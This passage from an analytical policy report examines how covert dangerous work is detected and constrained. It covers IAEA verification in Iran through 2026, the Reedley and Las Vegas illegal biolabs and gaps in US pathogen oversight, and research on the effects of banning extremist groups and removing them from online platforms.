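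In September 2009 Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. A few days later the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly, and American officials said their intelligence services had known about it for some time. By then Iran had gone back to the older reporting rule, which the agency said Iran had no right to do unilaterally. Inspectors visited Fordow that October, and it became a declared site. The inspectors had not discovered either plant, but once others had exposed the plants, the agency had the legal right and the staff to inspect them.

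### The 2015 agreement and its decline

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear work, including a 3.67% cap on enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. The monitoring went well beyond ordinary inspections, and inspectors tracked the manufacture of centrifuge parts as well as the uranium. A state that can make centrifuges unobserved can install them somewhere the agency does not know about. If inspectors know how many centrifuges a state has made, they are more likely to notice that some are missing.

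The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of applying the Additional Protocol and verifying the 2015 agreement at €10.4 million a year. It also describes how the monitoring declined. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the agency was still verifying Iran's commitments. A year later Iran began abandoning those commitments step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed the surveillance equipment the agency had installed under the agreement.

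| Period | What inspectors could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared uranium, enrichment plants, centrifuge manufacture and other locations under the Additional Protocol | Any secret site that neither they nor intelligence agencies had reason to suspect |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared uranium and the known enrichment plants | The making of centrifuges, and other locations under the protocol |
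| June 2025 to February 2026 | Undamaged sites, from time to time | The bombed plants and the enriched uranium |
| Since 28 February 2026 | The Bushehr power station | Every other declared facility |

When Iran removed the equipment, the agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from one inspection to the next. It does not expect to restore that record for centrifuge production, because no later inspection can show everything that happened while nobody was watching. Iran may have made centrifuges in those years that are not at any declared site.

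The agency still had good information about the uranium. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, and their measurements showed that Iran was accumulating uranium enriched to 60%. A bomb needs about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty to have produced such material. Its behaviour in this period resembled what Narang calls hedging, in which a state builds up its abilities under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to make a weapon. Inspectors could report the growing stock but had no power to stop it.

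### June 2025 and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement, because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency it planned a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to examine it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

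The agency visited Fordow on 10 June and one of the Natanz plants on 11 June. By the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. An unusually detailed record of Iran's uranium stopped within three weeks because inspectors could not work during the bombing and Iran would not let them resume afterwards.

The IAEA says it last verified Iran's uranium stocks on 17 May 2025. Its later figures imply that Iran then had 408.6 kg enriched to up to 60%. Officials now quote 440.9 kg, which is the agency's estimate for 13 June, based on Iranian information, its own checks and the plants' past output. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) adds that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, so only 8 kg rests on estimation alone. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify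 Iran's stockpile*, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

Inspections partly resumed in the autumn of 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and inspectors returned to undamaged sites. European governments then triggered the return of UN sanctions, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. The IAEA saw new damage at Natanz and at the heavy-water plant near Arak in satellite images from March 2026, although The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* states that neither the United States nor Israel has launched major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025.

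In June 2026, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium while the IAEA monitored the work, according to a Persian version of the agency's latest report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In September, the agency's governing board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

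The latest report is dated 13 November 2026. The agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, which the 2025 strikes had not damaged. The agency could not locate the 440.9 kg or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It therefore could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, but it has published no evidence that Iran diverted it.

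Satellites supply some useful information, but they can't measure what is inside an underground container. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, The Times of Israel reported. In October he saw no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding its damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

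The new plant at Isfahan shows that inspectors learn little from a declaration if they can't visit the site. Iran declared the plant, but seventeen months later the agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, as Asharq Al-Awsat also reported. Diplomats think it may be in the same tunnels.

### Who ended the observation

Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that the agency can't treat its loss of information separately from the bombing that caused it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. He also questioned whether information from inspections might help the United States choose targets. The United States was threatening further strikes and had offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western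 powers demand inspections* reports that Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that full inspections could resume only after hostilities and threats ended and Iran received guarantees.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that a state can't suspend its inspection agreement and that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites. They jointly complained about Iranian "stonewalling" on 19 November (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

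The strikes can explain only part of the gap in what inspectors know. Iran ended the monitoring of centrifuge production more than four years before the strikes, so they can't explain that loss. They can explain much of the gap in the uranium record, because inspectors were still checking the uranium when the attacks began. But the fighting of June 2025 does not explain why Iran was still refusing access five months later, after it had agreed on procedures for the bombed sites. Iran may fear another attack, and it may also want to keep others uncertain about what it has left.

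Iran's fear has some basis even if the inspectors never share information improperly. The agency reports the location and contents of plants to its member states, including states that might bomb those plants. Aleph stopped fully reporting its assets once its creditors could use the information. Iran has a stronger reason to hold back, since an enemy could use an accurate report to decide where to strike. Inspections work better when the inspected state expects that telling the truth will make it safer, or at least no worse off.

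It is still unclear whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely. They removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, which may have added years to some routes to a weapon. They also left a stock of uranium that needs little further enrichment in places inspectors can't check. Eighteen months is too short a time to judge the result. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq, by comparison, covers a decade and draws on evidence that came out long afterwards.

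### Estimating the undetected risk

A rough calculation, using the same method as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, shows how much detection matters. Suppose that one secret attempt to build a bomb begins somewhere in the world every ten years on average. If the authorities detect 90% of attempts, the expected number of undetected attempts per decade is 0.1. If they detect 50%, it is 0.5. If attempts occur independently, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in a decade rises from about 10% to about 39%.

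Both inputs are assumptions. The paper uses 0.05 attempts a year, supported partly by a count of four secret programmes that outsiders uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. That gives about 0.11 discoveries a year, or 0.06 without the two programmes that began before 1991. The paper's 90% detection rate is an inspection target, not a measured result.

A record of discoveries also understates the number of attempts, because it leaves out undiscovered ones. If the world discovers 0.1 attempts a year and detects 90% of them, there are about 0.11 attempts a year, and about 0.11 go undetected in a decade. If it detects only half, there are 0.2 attempts a year, and one goes undetected in a decade. The same record is therefore compatible with a risk from undetected attempts that is nine times as high.

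The two inputs may also affect each other, because states may be more willing to try when they think they can avoid detection. The paper allows for this in a scenario where the technology that helps secret programmes improves very quickly. Its ten-year total rises from 0.40 to 1.44 undetected attempts when weaker detection also encourages more states to try. The modellers again assumed the size of that effect. Iran is hard to place in such a count because inspectors monitored its uranium for years before the agency lost track of it, and nobody outside the country can say whether a secret attempt has begun.

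## Private biology laboratories in the United States

Private biology leaves fewer traces than nuclear work, where inspectors can weigh uranium and look for large buildings. Microbes multiply, many dangerous ones occur in nature, and anyone can buy most of the equipment. The FBI's policy towards amateur biologists has been to leave their work legal and get to know them. This policy is weaker than observed operation, because an agent has no general right to inspect a law-abiding hobbyist's laboratory and usually needs an invitation. It also does little about people who avoid both the police and other biologists, such as the operator of an unlicensed laboratory that a local official found in Reedley, California, in December 2022.

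### From a raid to an invitation

In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, who used bacteria in his exhibitions, called 911 because his wife had died in the night. The police noticed his laboratory equipment and alerted the FBI, whose agents searched the house in protective suits. His wife had died of heart failure, and the bacteria were harmless. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, though never with bioterrorism, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. Amateur biologists could reasonably conclude that it was risky to let the police see a home laboratory.

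The FBI then tried to win them over. Edward You, a biochemist who became an agent in its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, explains the approach in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. Each of the bureau's 56 field offices has at least one coordinator trained in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The coordinators get to know the universities, companies and amateur groups in their area. Edward You talked to students at iGEM, an international competition in engineering organisms.

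An agent who knows a laboratory can tell a hobbyist's incubator from something more dangerous. Hobbyists may also tell an agent they know about a worry that seems too slight for an emergency call. Edward You wanted scientists to ring their coordinator even if they could say only that something didn't look right. They might notice strange questions about their research, or a suspicious order for materials, long before the police did. He called this a "neighborhood watch" and told amateurs that it protected them too, since criminals might steal their technology or recruit their members. He also doubted that regulators could keep up with the science, and said in a 2010 talk to amateurs, transcribed by diyhpl.us, that biosecurity "really is up to the community".

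### What the outreach achieved

No published study appears to have tested whether the outreach prevented any harm. When the Combating Terrorism Center asked Edward You whether amateur laboratories had produced any leads, he said there had been "no identified threats", but that amateurs had helped the FBI understand where the technology was heading. He also said scientists in general reported possible crimes very quickly. He gave no figures or examples, and he was describing his own programme.

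The FBI might have found no threats because amateurs are harmless, because its contacts deter the few who are dangerous, or because dangerous people stay away. Suppose its agents knew 5,000 amateurs well, and that these were typical of all amateurs. Finding no threat among them would be fairly good evidence that fewer than about six amateurs in 10,000 are dangerous. If the agents and their contacts would notice only half of the dangerous ones, the limit rises to about twelve. But the amateurs the FBI knows are probably not typical, because they chose to talk to it.

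Other evidence about amateurs is mostly reassuring. *DIY biology*, which lists 64 community laboratories, cites surveys in which many members had advanced degrees in the natural sciences. Akst's *Don't Fear DIYbio* reports that the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, judged in 2013 that amateurs were unlikely to pose a serious threat. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, lists the idea that amateurs could help bioterrorists among the "myths" about the field, and traces it to predictions about what people would soon be able to do in a garage. However, surveys only cover people who are willing to answer them, and an advanced degree shows that someone is skilled but not that they mean well. Edward You thought amateurs had limited abilities but expected this to change as costs fell.

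Critics object that the policy turns hobbyists into informants. Members have to judge one another, and may report a newcomer for having an unusual project. If wary people leave as a result, the FBI loses track of some of the people it most wants to know about. Many European amateurs remembered the raid on Kurtz and distrusted the FBI. Cathal Garvey, a biologist in Cork, said it had no legal standing to tell Europeans what to do, though he was willing to talk to the Irish authorities. Todd Kuiken, who studied the movement at the Wilson Center, was sceptical at first but came to think the relationship had benefited both sides in the United States.

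This kind of trust also depends on particular people. Edward You has left the FBI after more than twenty years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror*. Amateurs who trusted him may not trust his successors.

The FBI's outreach has not ended alarming visits to home laboratories. *Law Enforcement Investigate Teen's Experiments in Irvine Again* (2026) reports that police, FBI agents and firefighters went to a house in Irvine, California, in July 2026, where a teenager was reportedly experimenting with chemicals. Officials had already investigated the teenager's home laboratory in February. *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (Silva, 2026) describes an 18-year-old university graduate doing independent cancer research, whose family's lawyer calls the affair a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. If the lawyer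 is right, an agent who knew the teenager might have settled the matter with a phone call.

### Germany's rule about where the work happens

German law allows genetic engineering only in licensed or registered facilities. Anyone who does it elsewhere risks a fine of up to €50,000 or, in some cases, up to three years in prison. In January 2017, when companies were selling gene-editing kits by post, the federal consumer protection office publicly reminded amateurs of these penalties. Amateurs may still do biology that doesn't alter genes, or use space in a licensed laboratory.

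Nobody seems to have measured what the rule did to amateur work. A useful study would count separately the people who gave up, those who moved to licensed laboratories or other countries, and those who carried on in private. Comparisons between countries are only a rough guide, because a stricter country may have fewer amateurs for reasons other than its laws. *DIY biology* describes the American amateur scene as the most mature and the least regulated. Canada is moderately permissive and its public health agency works with amateurs, but its scene is smaller, partly because amateur laboratories there can't get federal research money.

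The German law helps the authorities because it covers storing genetically modified organisms as well as making them. Officials who find such organisms in an unlicensed building have evidence of an offence, whatever the owner intended. American officials had no equally simple grounds for action when they found engineered mice in Reedley.

### The warehouse in Reedley

Jesalyn Harper enforced building rules in Reedley, a farming town of about 26,000 people. She noticed a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse, and the people working there let her in. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November 2023, reports that she saw thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of diseases, and about 1,000 mice in crowded conditions. Later inspections found 32 refrigerators and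 freezers, some of them failing for lack of power, and chemicals that could burn or explode. A worker said the mice had been genetically engineered to catch the virus that causes COVID-19.

The man in charge was Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen living under the name David He. He had an outstanding arrest warrant in Canada, where a court had ordered him to pay C$330 million for stealing American intellectual property. His company, Universal Meditech, sold COVID tests.

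A private lawsuit had exposed the laboratory months before Harper saw the hose. According to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, a customer sued the company in mid-2022 and obtained a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno. The premises contained boxes of Chinese tests, an unsealed animal room, and refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, but Zhu then moved the business to neighbouring Reedley and changed its name. Prosecutors say he was trying to escape the lawsuit, while the congressional committee mentions a fire and a threat of eviction.

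### How the agencies responded

Harper reported the warehouse to Fresno County and the FBI. About two months later, according to local officials, the FBI told her it had closed its inquiry because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction there. The FBI was probably right, but the building was still full of badly stored pathogens. Local officials obtained an inspection warrant and went back on 16 March 2023.

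The officials then spent months trying to get help from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. They told the House Select Committee on the CCP that CDC staff refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up on them. The agency responded only after their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. Its staff visited from 2 to 4 May and listed, from the labels, at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. They tested nothing, even when local officials offered to pay. Much of this account comes from officials who were angry with the CDC, but the committee also obtained an email in which the agency said it saw no urgent need for tests because most of the material it could identify fell outside its authority or posed no serious threat to public health.

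A court had ordered the local authorities to destroy the samples. In July, officials and contractors carrying out the order reported a freezer labeled "Ebola" with sealed silver bags inside. They emailed the CDC one afternoon and had destroyed the bags by the time it replied the next morning. Nobody could produce a photograph of the label, and the CDC's staff did not remember seeing it. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) credits CDC investigators with finding the freezer, but it does not appear in their report. The label may well have existed, since the committee received written statements about it, but there is no evidence that the freezer contained the virus.

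### What the laboratory was for

The committee could not explain why a fraudulent seller of tests would keep so many pathogens. It believed Zhu bought counterfeit tests and relabelled them, which did not require microbes or mice. It also found more than $1.3 million in unexplained payments from Chinese banks. However, it concluded that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not fit a biological weapons programme.

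The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, later said that the CDC, the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had determined that the animals and pathogens came from a failed attempt to make COVID tests in Fresno and posed no risk to humans. The account of where they came from is plausible, and it answers much of the committee's question about motive. The claim that they posed no risk is harder to accept, because the CDC had left thousands of coded or unlabelled vials untested. The committee's view that the danger can no longer be known seems fairer, although the agencies may have had evidence they did not publish.

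On 5 May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all twelve counts, which were for fraud, selling substandard and misbranded tests, and lying to the FDA. None was for making or possessing biological weapons. In October his lawyers asked for a new trial. The court set a hearing on the request for 16 November and postponed his sentencing to 14 December, KMJ reported.

### The garage in Las Vegas

On 9 January 2026 a house cleaner told the FBI about a garage in Las Vegas that smelled like a hospital. She said that she and a colleague had become seriously ill about five days after entering it in April 2025, according to Spears's *Police source describes falling 'deathly ill' after entering garage where 'illegal lab'*. Investigators searched the house on 31 January. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty for operating separate* traces the house to a company registered to David He, the name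 Zhu used.

This time the FBI tested what it found and had results within weeks. Most of the items were consistent with components for medical test kits, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. The FBI also found older influenza samples, but genetic sequencing showed they were neither new nor engineered, and the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public. The cleaner's belief that the garage made people ill remains an allegation. Investigators suspect, but have not established, that the materials were left over from Reedley or from a medical laboratory Zhu had failed to open in Las Vegas.

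Nevada prosecutors charged the property manager with improperly disposing of hydrochloric acid, under a law that also covers weapons of mass destruction. Federal prosecutors charged him with illegally possessing guns. None of the charges concerned pathogens. A court dismissed the federal case without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring it again. KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped* reported in May 2026 that the state charge remained.

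### Who noticed

| Place and date | Who raised the alarm | What drew attention | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno, mid-2022 | A customer suing the company | Faulty tests | Imported tests, and pathogens and toxins in drinks containers |
| Reedley, December 2022 | A code-enforcement officer | A hose and a bad smell | Labels naming at least 20 infectious agents, but no test results |
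| Las Vegas, January 2026 | A house cleaner | A smell, and illness she blamed on the garage | Test-kit components and old influenza samples |

None of these people was a fellow biologist of the kind the FBI had hoped to recruit. Zhu hired people who had sold phones or worked in supermarkets. Several testified that they knew the false labelling was wrong but feared losing their jobs and being hurt by Zhu. The employees were poorly placed to judge the biology, whereas insiders at an AI company usually understand the work. Peer reporting works only if someone doing dangerous work has knowledgeable peers who feel safe enough to speak.

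Local officials and cleaners can find hidden laboratories because they enter buildings for other reasons. Harper could demand changes regardless of what was in the vials, because the building broke wiring and plumbing rules. Japanese police similarly disrupted Aum's weapons work in 1990 while investigating a land purchase. But Zhu was careless, and a more careful operator might have given Harper no reason to inspect the building. The House committee's chairman said that nobody knows how many other secret laboratories the country has, and three chance discoveries connected to one man are too little evidence for an estimate.

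Hiding may also have made the laboratory more dangerous to its neighbours. Hiring a licensed company to remove medical waste would have created a record, and the operators did not hire one. A worker said they had told him to throw dead mice into a dumpster. But the Fresno premises were filthy before the move, so ordinary negligence may explain much of the squalor.

### Rules that follow federal money

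The United States strictly regulates "select agents", the microbes and toxins that the government considers severe threats, and anyone who wants to hold one must register. For other pathogens, federal oversight depends largely on who funds the research. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a finding by government auditors that nobody oversees privately funded research on them, even if it aims to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Federal law also did not require sellers of these pathogens to check a buyer's identity, although it requires shops to do so for some cold medicines. Zhu's companies bought pathogens from respected American laboratories, much as Aum bought chemicals through front companies.

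The Reedley laboratory still broke many rules. It had no licence, it mishandled medical waste, and the committee found evidence that it had imported infectious material without a permit. But officials can enforce these rules only if they know there is something to check, and no inspectorate was responsible for finding the laboratory. The CDC, for example, had no evident way to learn of an undeclared import.

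The committee wanted identity checks on people who buy pathogens and a comprehensive federal system that would still allow responsible research. Fresno's city council gave initial approval to its own laboratory ordinance in August 2023. In 2024 the federal government issued a new policy on dangerous research, but it again covered only federally funded work. Some biosafety specialists feared that this would push research to less regulated places. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement for that policy and a strategy on dangerous research done without federal money. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted in scheme to sell millions of faulty COVID tests* (2026) still described a lack of laws on small independent laboratories.

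The rules on ordering DNA had a similar gap. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A 2024 federal framework required recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen this way, but it did not bind private buyers. The order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise the framework, but the deadline passed that August without a replacement. Screening would probably not have exposed Zhu anyway, because his companies bought existing microbes.

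David Gillum, a biosafety specialist, has proposed a national agency to combine scattered federal responsibilities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* includes a supportive reply from a former FBI agent, who argues that oversight will last only if it also strengthens the community of people doing the work. A new agency would need a way to learn which buildings to visit. Sellers' records would have been a good start in Zhu's case, even if he had bought under a false name, because they would have shown pathogens going to a company with no laboratory licence. Such records would not identify someone who collected microbes from nature.

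## What happens to extremist groups that are banned

Aum, the Soviet programme and the Reedley laboratory are single cases, and nobody can observe what each would have done under different rules. Governments and internet companies have shut down hundreds of ordinary extremist groups, and researchers have compared some of them with groups left alone. These comparisons are the best evidence of how suppression affects a group. However, most of these groups sought followers and publicity or carried out many conventional attacks, rather than developing weapons technology, so the results apply only partly to a secret laboratory.

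### Security against control

Jacob Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma*, treats running a violent secret organisation as a management problem, because its leaders and members want different things. Some members waste the group's money or keep it for themselves, and others reduce support for the group by their choice of targets. A company would deal with this through accounts, regular meetings and written instructions. A secret organisation can use the same tools, but any of them may lead the police to its members. The Modern War Institute describes the dilemma as a trade-off between security and command and control.

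Boing Boing (2013) summarises an article in which Shapiro explains why leaders take this risk. The people who join such groups tend to be passionate and undisciplined. Successful leaders, from the IRA to al-Qaeda, therefore kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending, even though the capture of a leader could then bring down the whole organisation. Groups without this control carried out overlapping, self-defeating attacks and lost control of their spending.

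A ban makes it more dangerous for a group to meet and keep records, which pushes its leaders to give up some control over members in exchange for security. The group will probably become smaller, because any recruit might be an informer, and less competent, because members can't easily train together or check each other's work. But it will not necessarily become less violent. Leaders also restrain their followers, and a follower who has lost contact with them may attack on his own.

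Making an advanced weapon takes more coordination than a shooting. Somebody has to order materials, record which methods worked and find out why others failed, so secrecy should damage a weapons project more than a campaign of simple attacks. Aum's biologists and the divided Soviet teams both struggled to coordinate under secrecy. The trade-off between secrecy and coordination is weaker in a small group whose members live together and share a purpose, like the dozen or so people in Aum's inner circle, who had little need for written orders. Shapiro relies partly on terrorists' internal documents, which may under-represent groups that wrote little down and were never caught.

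### The American terrorist list

In 1997 the United States created a list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations that initially had 28 groups, including Aum. Financial institutions must freeze a listed group's funds, Americans who support it can go to prison, and the government can refuse entry to its members. *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation, International Cooperation, and Terrorism* (Phillips, 2018) tested whether groups carried out fewer attacks after being listed.

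He used data on 390 groups worldwide from 1970 to 2006, including 41 that were on the list at some point. For each group and year, he measured the change in the number of attacks from the year before. His main model controlled for the group's age, its previous attacks, the loss of its leaders, and the population, income and political system of its home country. It also controlled for lasting differences between groups.

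Phillips found that listed groups in countries allied with the United States carried out about 16 fewer attacks from one year to the next, relative to unlisted groups. He found no clear effect elsewhere. He thinks listing depends on foreign governments to trace money, share intelligence and make arrests. Using a second measure of alignment with the United States, he estimated about 12 fewer attacks a year for a listed group in the Philippines, but no clear change for one in Indonesia. The United States listed the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah in 2002, and Indonesia did not ban it until 2008.

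The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The estimate for allied countries falls to about 12 attacks if the data start in 1997, and to about three if the model doesn't control for every lasting difference between groups. A group that carries out five attacks a year can't carry out 16 fewer, so a few very active groups probably account for much of the average. Aum had stopped its attacks before the list existed, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence.

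American officials do not pick groups for the list at random, which could also bias the comparison. They left the Taliban off partly because listing it might have complicated negotiations. But they listed many groups together in 1997, so the timing did not depend much on how strong each group was that year. Phillips also found similar results for deaths.

Many of the listed groups, such as the Basque separatists of ETA and the FARC guerrillas in Colombia, were already illegal at home, so the study does not directly test what happens when a legal group is driven underground. Listing cut these groups off from foreign donors, banks and business partners. The results suggest that a group that is already hidden does less harm when it loses access to the lawful economy, at least where local authorities cooperate.

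By the end of 2014 the US Treasury had blocked a modest sum, almost $22 million, belonging to people and groups under its terrorism sanctions. The fear of punishment may have mattered more. The fruit company Chiquita paid at least $1.7 million in extortion to a Colombian paramilitary group, then stopped, and had to pay a $25 million fine. Listed groups have responded by carrying cash, laundering money in new ways, and turning to kidnapping and drugs. These methods are harder for banks to detect, but police sometimes intercept the cash, and kidnappings leave victims and witnesses.

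Listing can also bring governments new intelligence. In 2001, as part of its cooperation with Spain against ETA, the United States offered to have its National Security Agency collect the communications of the group's members. Phillips cites an argument that American help contributed substantially to the arrests that followed. These results cover only the list's first decade. *The end of US-led global counter-terrorism?* (Phillips, 2025) describes a shift in American policy towards drug traffickers and gangs, which may respond differently to listing because they have large incomes.

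### European bans on far-right groups

European governments have often banned groups that had been operating openly, so these bans are closer to the choice between legality and prohibition. For *Proscribing right-wing extremist organizations in Europe*, Zeller and Vaughan (2023) worked with 45 specialists to identify 191 banned far-right organisations in the European Union and Britain. Since 1990 Germany had banned 54 and Britain nine. The dataset records the bans and the kinds of group involved, but not what the members did next. Earlier studies had found that some bans disrupted the far right while others led it to adapt and even benefit, and Zeller and Vaughan thought it too early to generalise.

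The timing of bans makes their effects hard to measure. Zeller (2026) reports in *From Reaction to Strategy* that Germany's federal governments banned 31 far-right organisations between 1990 and 2023, always when the far right was highly visible. Often the public was demanding action after a violent incident, sometimes one unconnected with the banned group. Activity tends to fall after a peak even without a ban, so simply comparing the months before and after a ban would make it look more effective than it was.

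France provides one of the few counts of individual people. In 2021 the government banned Génération Identitaire, an anti-immigration movement, and the closely related L'Alvarium. The two had 105 known affiliates before the bans. Afterwards, 56 were active in other far-right groups and 49, or about 47%, had dropped out of the network. Zeller says other cases had similar dropout rates. The 47% dropout rate is close to the share that a ban needed to deter in the simple model when hiding did not slow the work.

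The French figure may overstate the ban's deterrent effect, since some of the 49 would have left without it and others may have continued where researchers could not see them. The 56 who stayed active had moved into groups that researchers could still see and map.

Banned groups also come back under other names. After Finland banned the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement in 2020, former activists and sympathisers formed Kohti Vapautta ("Towards Freedom"), which a court banned in 2022 as a continuation of the earlier group. In Greece, the supreme court ruled in 2023 that the Hellenes party was continuing Golden Dawn, a banned neo-Nazi party, because a prominent Golden Dawn figure led it. Successors that want publicity are fairly easy to recognise, because they need known leaders and a public message to keep their supporters. It would be harder to recognise the successor to a secret laboratory,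 which would need neither.

Extremist groups are harder to police when they break up into small cells. When Germany tried to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD) in the early 2000s, activity increased among informal "comradeships", which Zeller says are harder to monitor. The Constitutional Court halted the case in 2003 because the security services had informants among the party's leaders. The state could therefore watch the legal party closely, but its attempted ban encouraged activity in groups it probably couldn't watch as well. Other German activists moved their financing to Poland, apparently to avoid scrutiny at home.

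Some people think a legal party gives extremists an alternative to violence. Europe Elects (2025) cites a 1996 study by the sociologist Ruud Koopmans, who found that far-right violence tended to be lower where far-right parties had stronger representation. This is a correlation, and the same conditions might produce both strong parties and less violence. The finding also concerns movements that want votes. Aum did contest an election in 1990, but losing made its leader more committed to his plans for destruction.

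The Loop's *Why democracies ban extremist organisations* says that in the German cases examined, banning one group plausibly discouraged others or limited their ability to operate. But Zeller notes that sympathisers can present a banned group as a victim of the state, which may strengthen their commitment.

### Removal from online platforms

Internet companies keep daily records of what people read and write, so researchers can measure the effects of removal from a platform in much more detail than those of a legal ban. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They followed the organisations' audiences, 26,359 people who had seen more than four of the removed members' posts or interacted with those members in the previous month. The removals took place on different dates, so audiences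 whose organisation had not yet been targeted served as a comparison.

Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. Afterwards the number fell by nearly half a post, or about a tenth. The number also fell when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members, so people were not simply replacing those posts with other hateful material on Facebook. The most frequent viewers of the organisation's posts saw and posted more hate at first, but this backlash had reversed within two months.

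Thomas and Wahedi worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and could not share the individual data, so outsiders can't fully check the result. They also saw only what people did on Facebook. More importantly, they measured the audience, not the several hundred people Facebook had removed. In a group making a weapon, those core members would be the main concern.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities to new websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most users from posting on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Leaders of both communities set up public sites and urged members to join them. The researchers compared activity in the 120 days before and after each measure, and matched usernames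 to trace 8,651 people from The_Donald and 286 from Incels.

| Measure | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted, before and after | 80,002 and 38,510 | 18,088 and 2,270 |
| Change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| Average posts per person, before and after | 37 and 73 | 20 and 181 |
| Change in posts by a typical traced person | −43% | −31% |
| Change in the toxic share of traced people's posts | +32% | No clear change |

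The people whom the researchers could trace to the new sites mostly posted less than before. Among the most active quarter of them, posting fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. The average number of posts per person was much higher on the new sites because casual members had stayed behind, so the increase doesn't show that the move energised the members.

The rise in toxicity on The_Donald is harder to dismiss, because the same people became more toxic after the move. They also used words such as "we" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. Toxicity may have risen partly because Reddit's moderators could no longer remove offensive posts, leaving members free to publish what they already wanted to say. The researchers scored toxicity with software, which can't show whether anyone had become more likely to commit violence.

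The total amount of toxic material probably still fell. On The_Donald as a whole, the toxic share of posts about the community's favourite targets rose by about 42% just after the move, while the total number of posts fell by 55%. If the toxic share of all posts rose by the same proportion, the number of toxic posts fell by about 36%. The toxic share would have had to more than double to offset the drop in posts.

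A paper reposted by HackerNoon distinguishes a forum's core members from its casual users. A campaign to force the forum offline interrupted it for several weeks, until the campaigners lost interest and users returned. Activity and traffic ended up at about half their previous level. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half the core members remained engaged. If such a forum began with 1,000 casual users and 100 core members, it would end with 130 and 50, and the core's share would rise from 9% to 28%. The forum would look far more committed even if nobody in it had changed, and despite having half as many core members.

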